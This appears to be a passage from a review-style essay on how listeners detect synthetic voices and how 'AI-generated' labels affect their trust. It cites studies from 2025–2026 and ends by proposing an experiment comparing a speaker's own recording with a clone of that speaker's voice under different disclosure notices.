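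Voice research has the same gap. Listeners need to be told when a voice is synthetic, because they often can't hear the difference. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which people recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. But listeners have also begun to doubt real speech. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. They spotted synthetic speech about as well as listeners had in 2021, but the share of real recordings wrongly called fake had risen from about 27% to 36%.

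Labelling voices causes the same problem as labelling faces. Studio Resonate, which works on audio advertisements, found that an AI label did as much harm to human voices as to AI voices, according to ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising*. Although 60% of its listeners were confident that they could tell the two apart, they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

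A label doesn't always make listeners more careful. Hebbel-Seeger (*Voices of Authority?!*, 2026) played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people and told them different things about its origin. Those who knew it was AI-generated reported less need to check its facts. The sample is small, but the result resembles the one in China, where a label made false health posts more believable. An expert who has a synthetic voice read her script therefore can't assume that the label will prompt listeners to look for errors.

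In an investment game in *Digital Lyrebirds*, people chose whether to trust a partner with money. They trusted an automated partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. Telling them that the partner was an autonomous agent had no discernible effect, according to Jotwell. Because the cloned voice was the listener's, the experiment tests a way of influencing people rather than the use of a synthetic voice to stand in for an author.

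Comments from some listeners suggest that they would see an undisclosed AI voice as a breach of trust. Radio Ink's *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* (2026) reports that most people in a July 2026 study of radio weren't bothered by an AI voice, and that those who objected complained mainly about trust rather than sound quality. One wrote, "It feels like the station is lying to listeners". Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio* describes interviews by Edison, an audience research company, in which podcast listeners said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they believed to be human turned out to be AI, even if the illusion had worked. Neither group was judging a host who had written the episode and cloned their own voice to read it.

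To test that case, researchers could borrow the crossed design of the face study. A speaker whom the audience already knows would write and record a script, and a clone of the speaker's voice would read the same script. Some listeners would hear each version without a notice, some with the notice "AI-generated voice", and some with a sentence explaining that the speaker wrote and approved every word. Comparing the two notices would show how much of the lost trust comes from the synthetic voice and how much from listeners assuming that nobody takes responsibility for the words.
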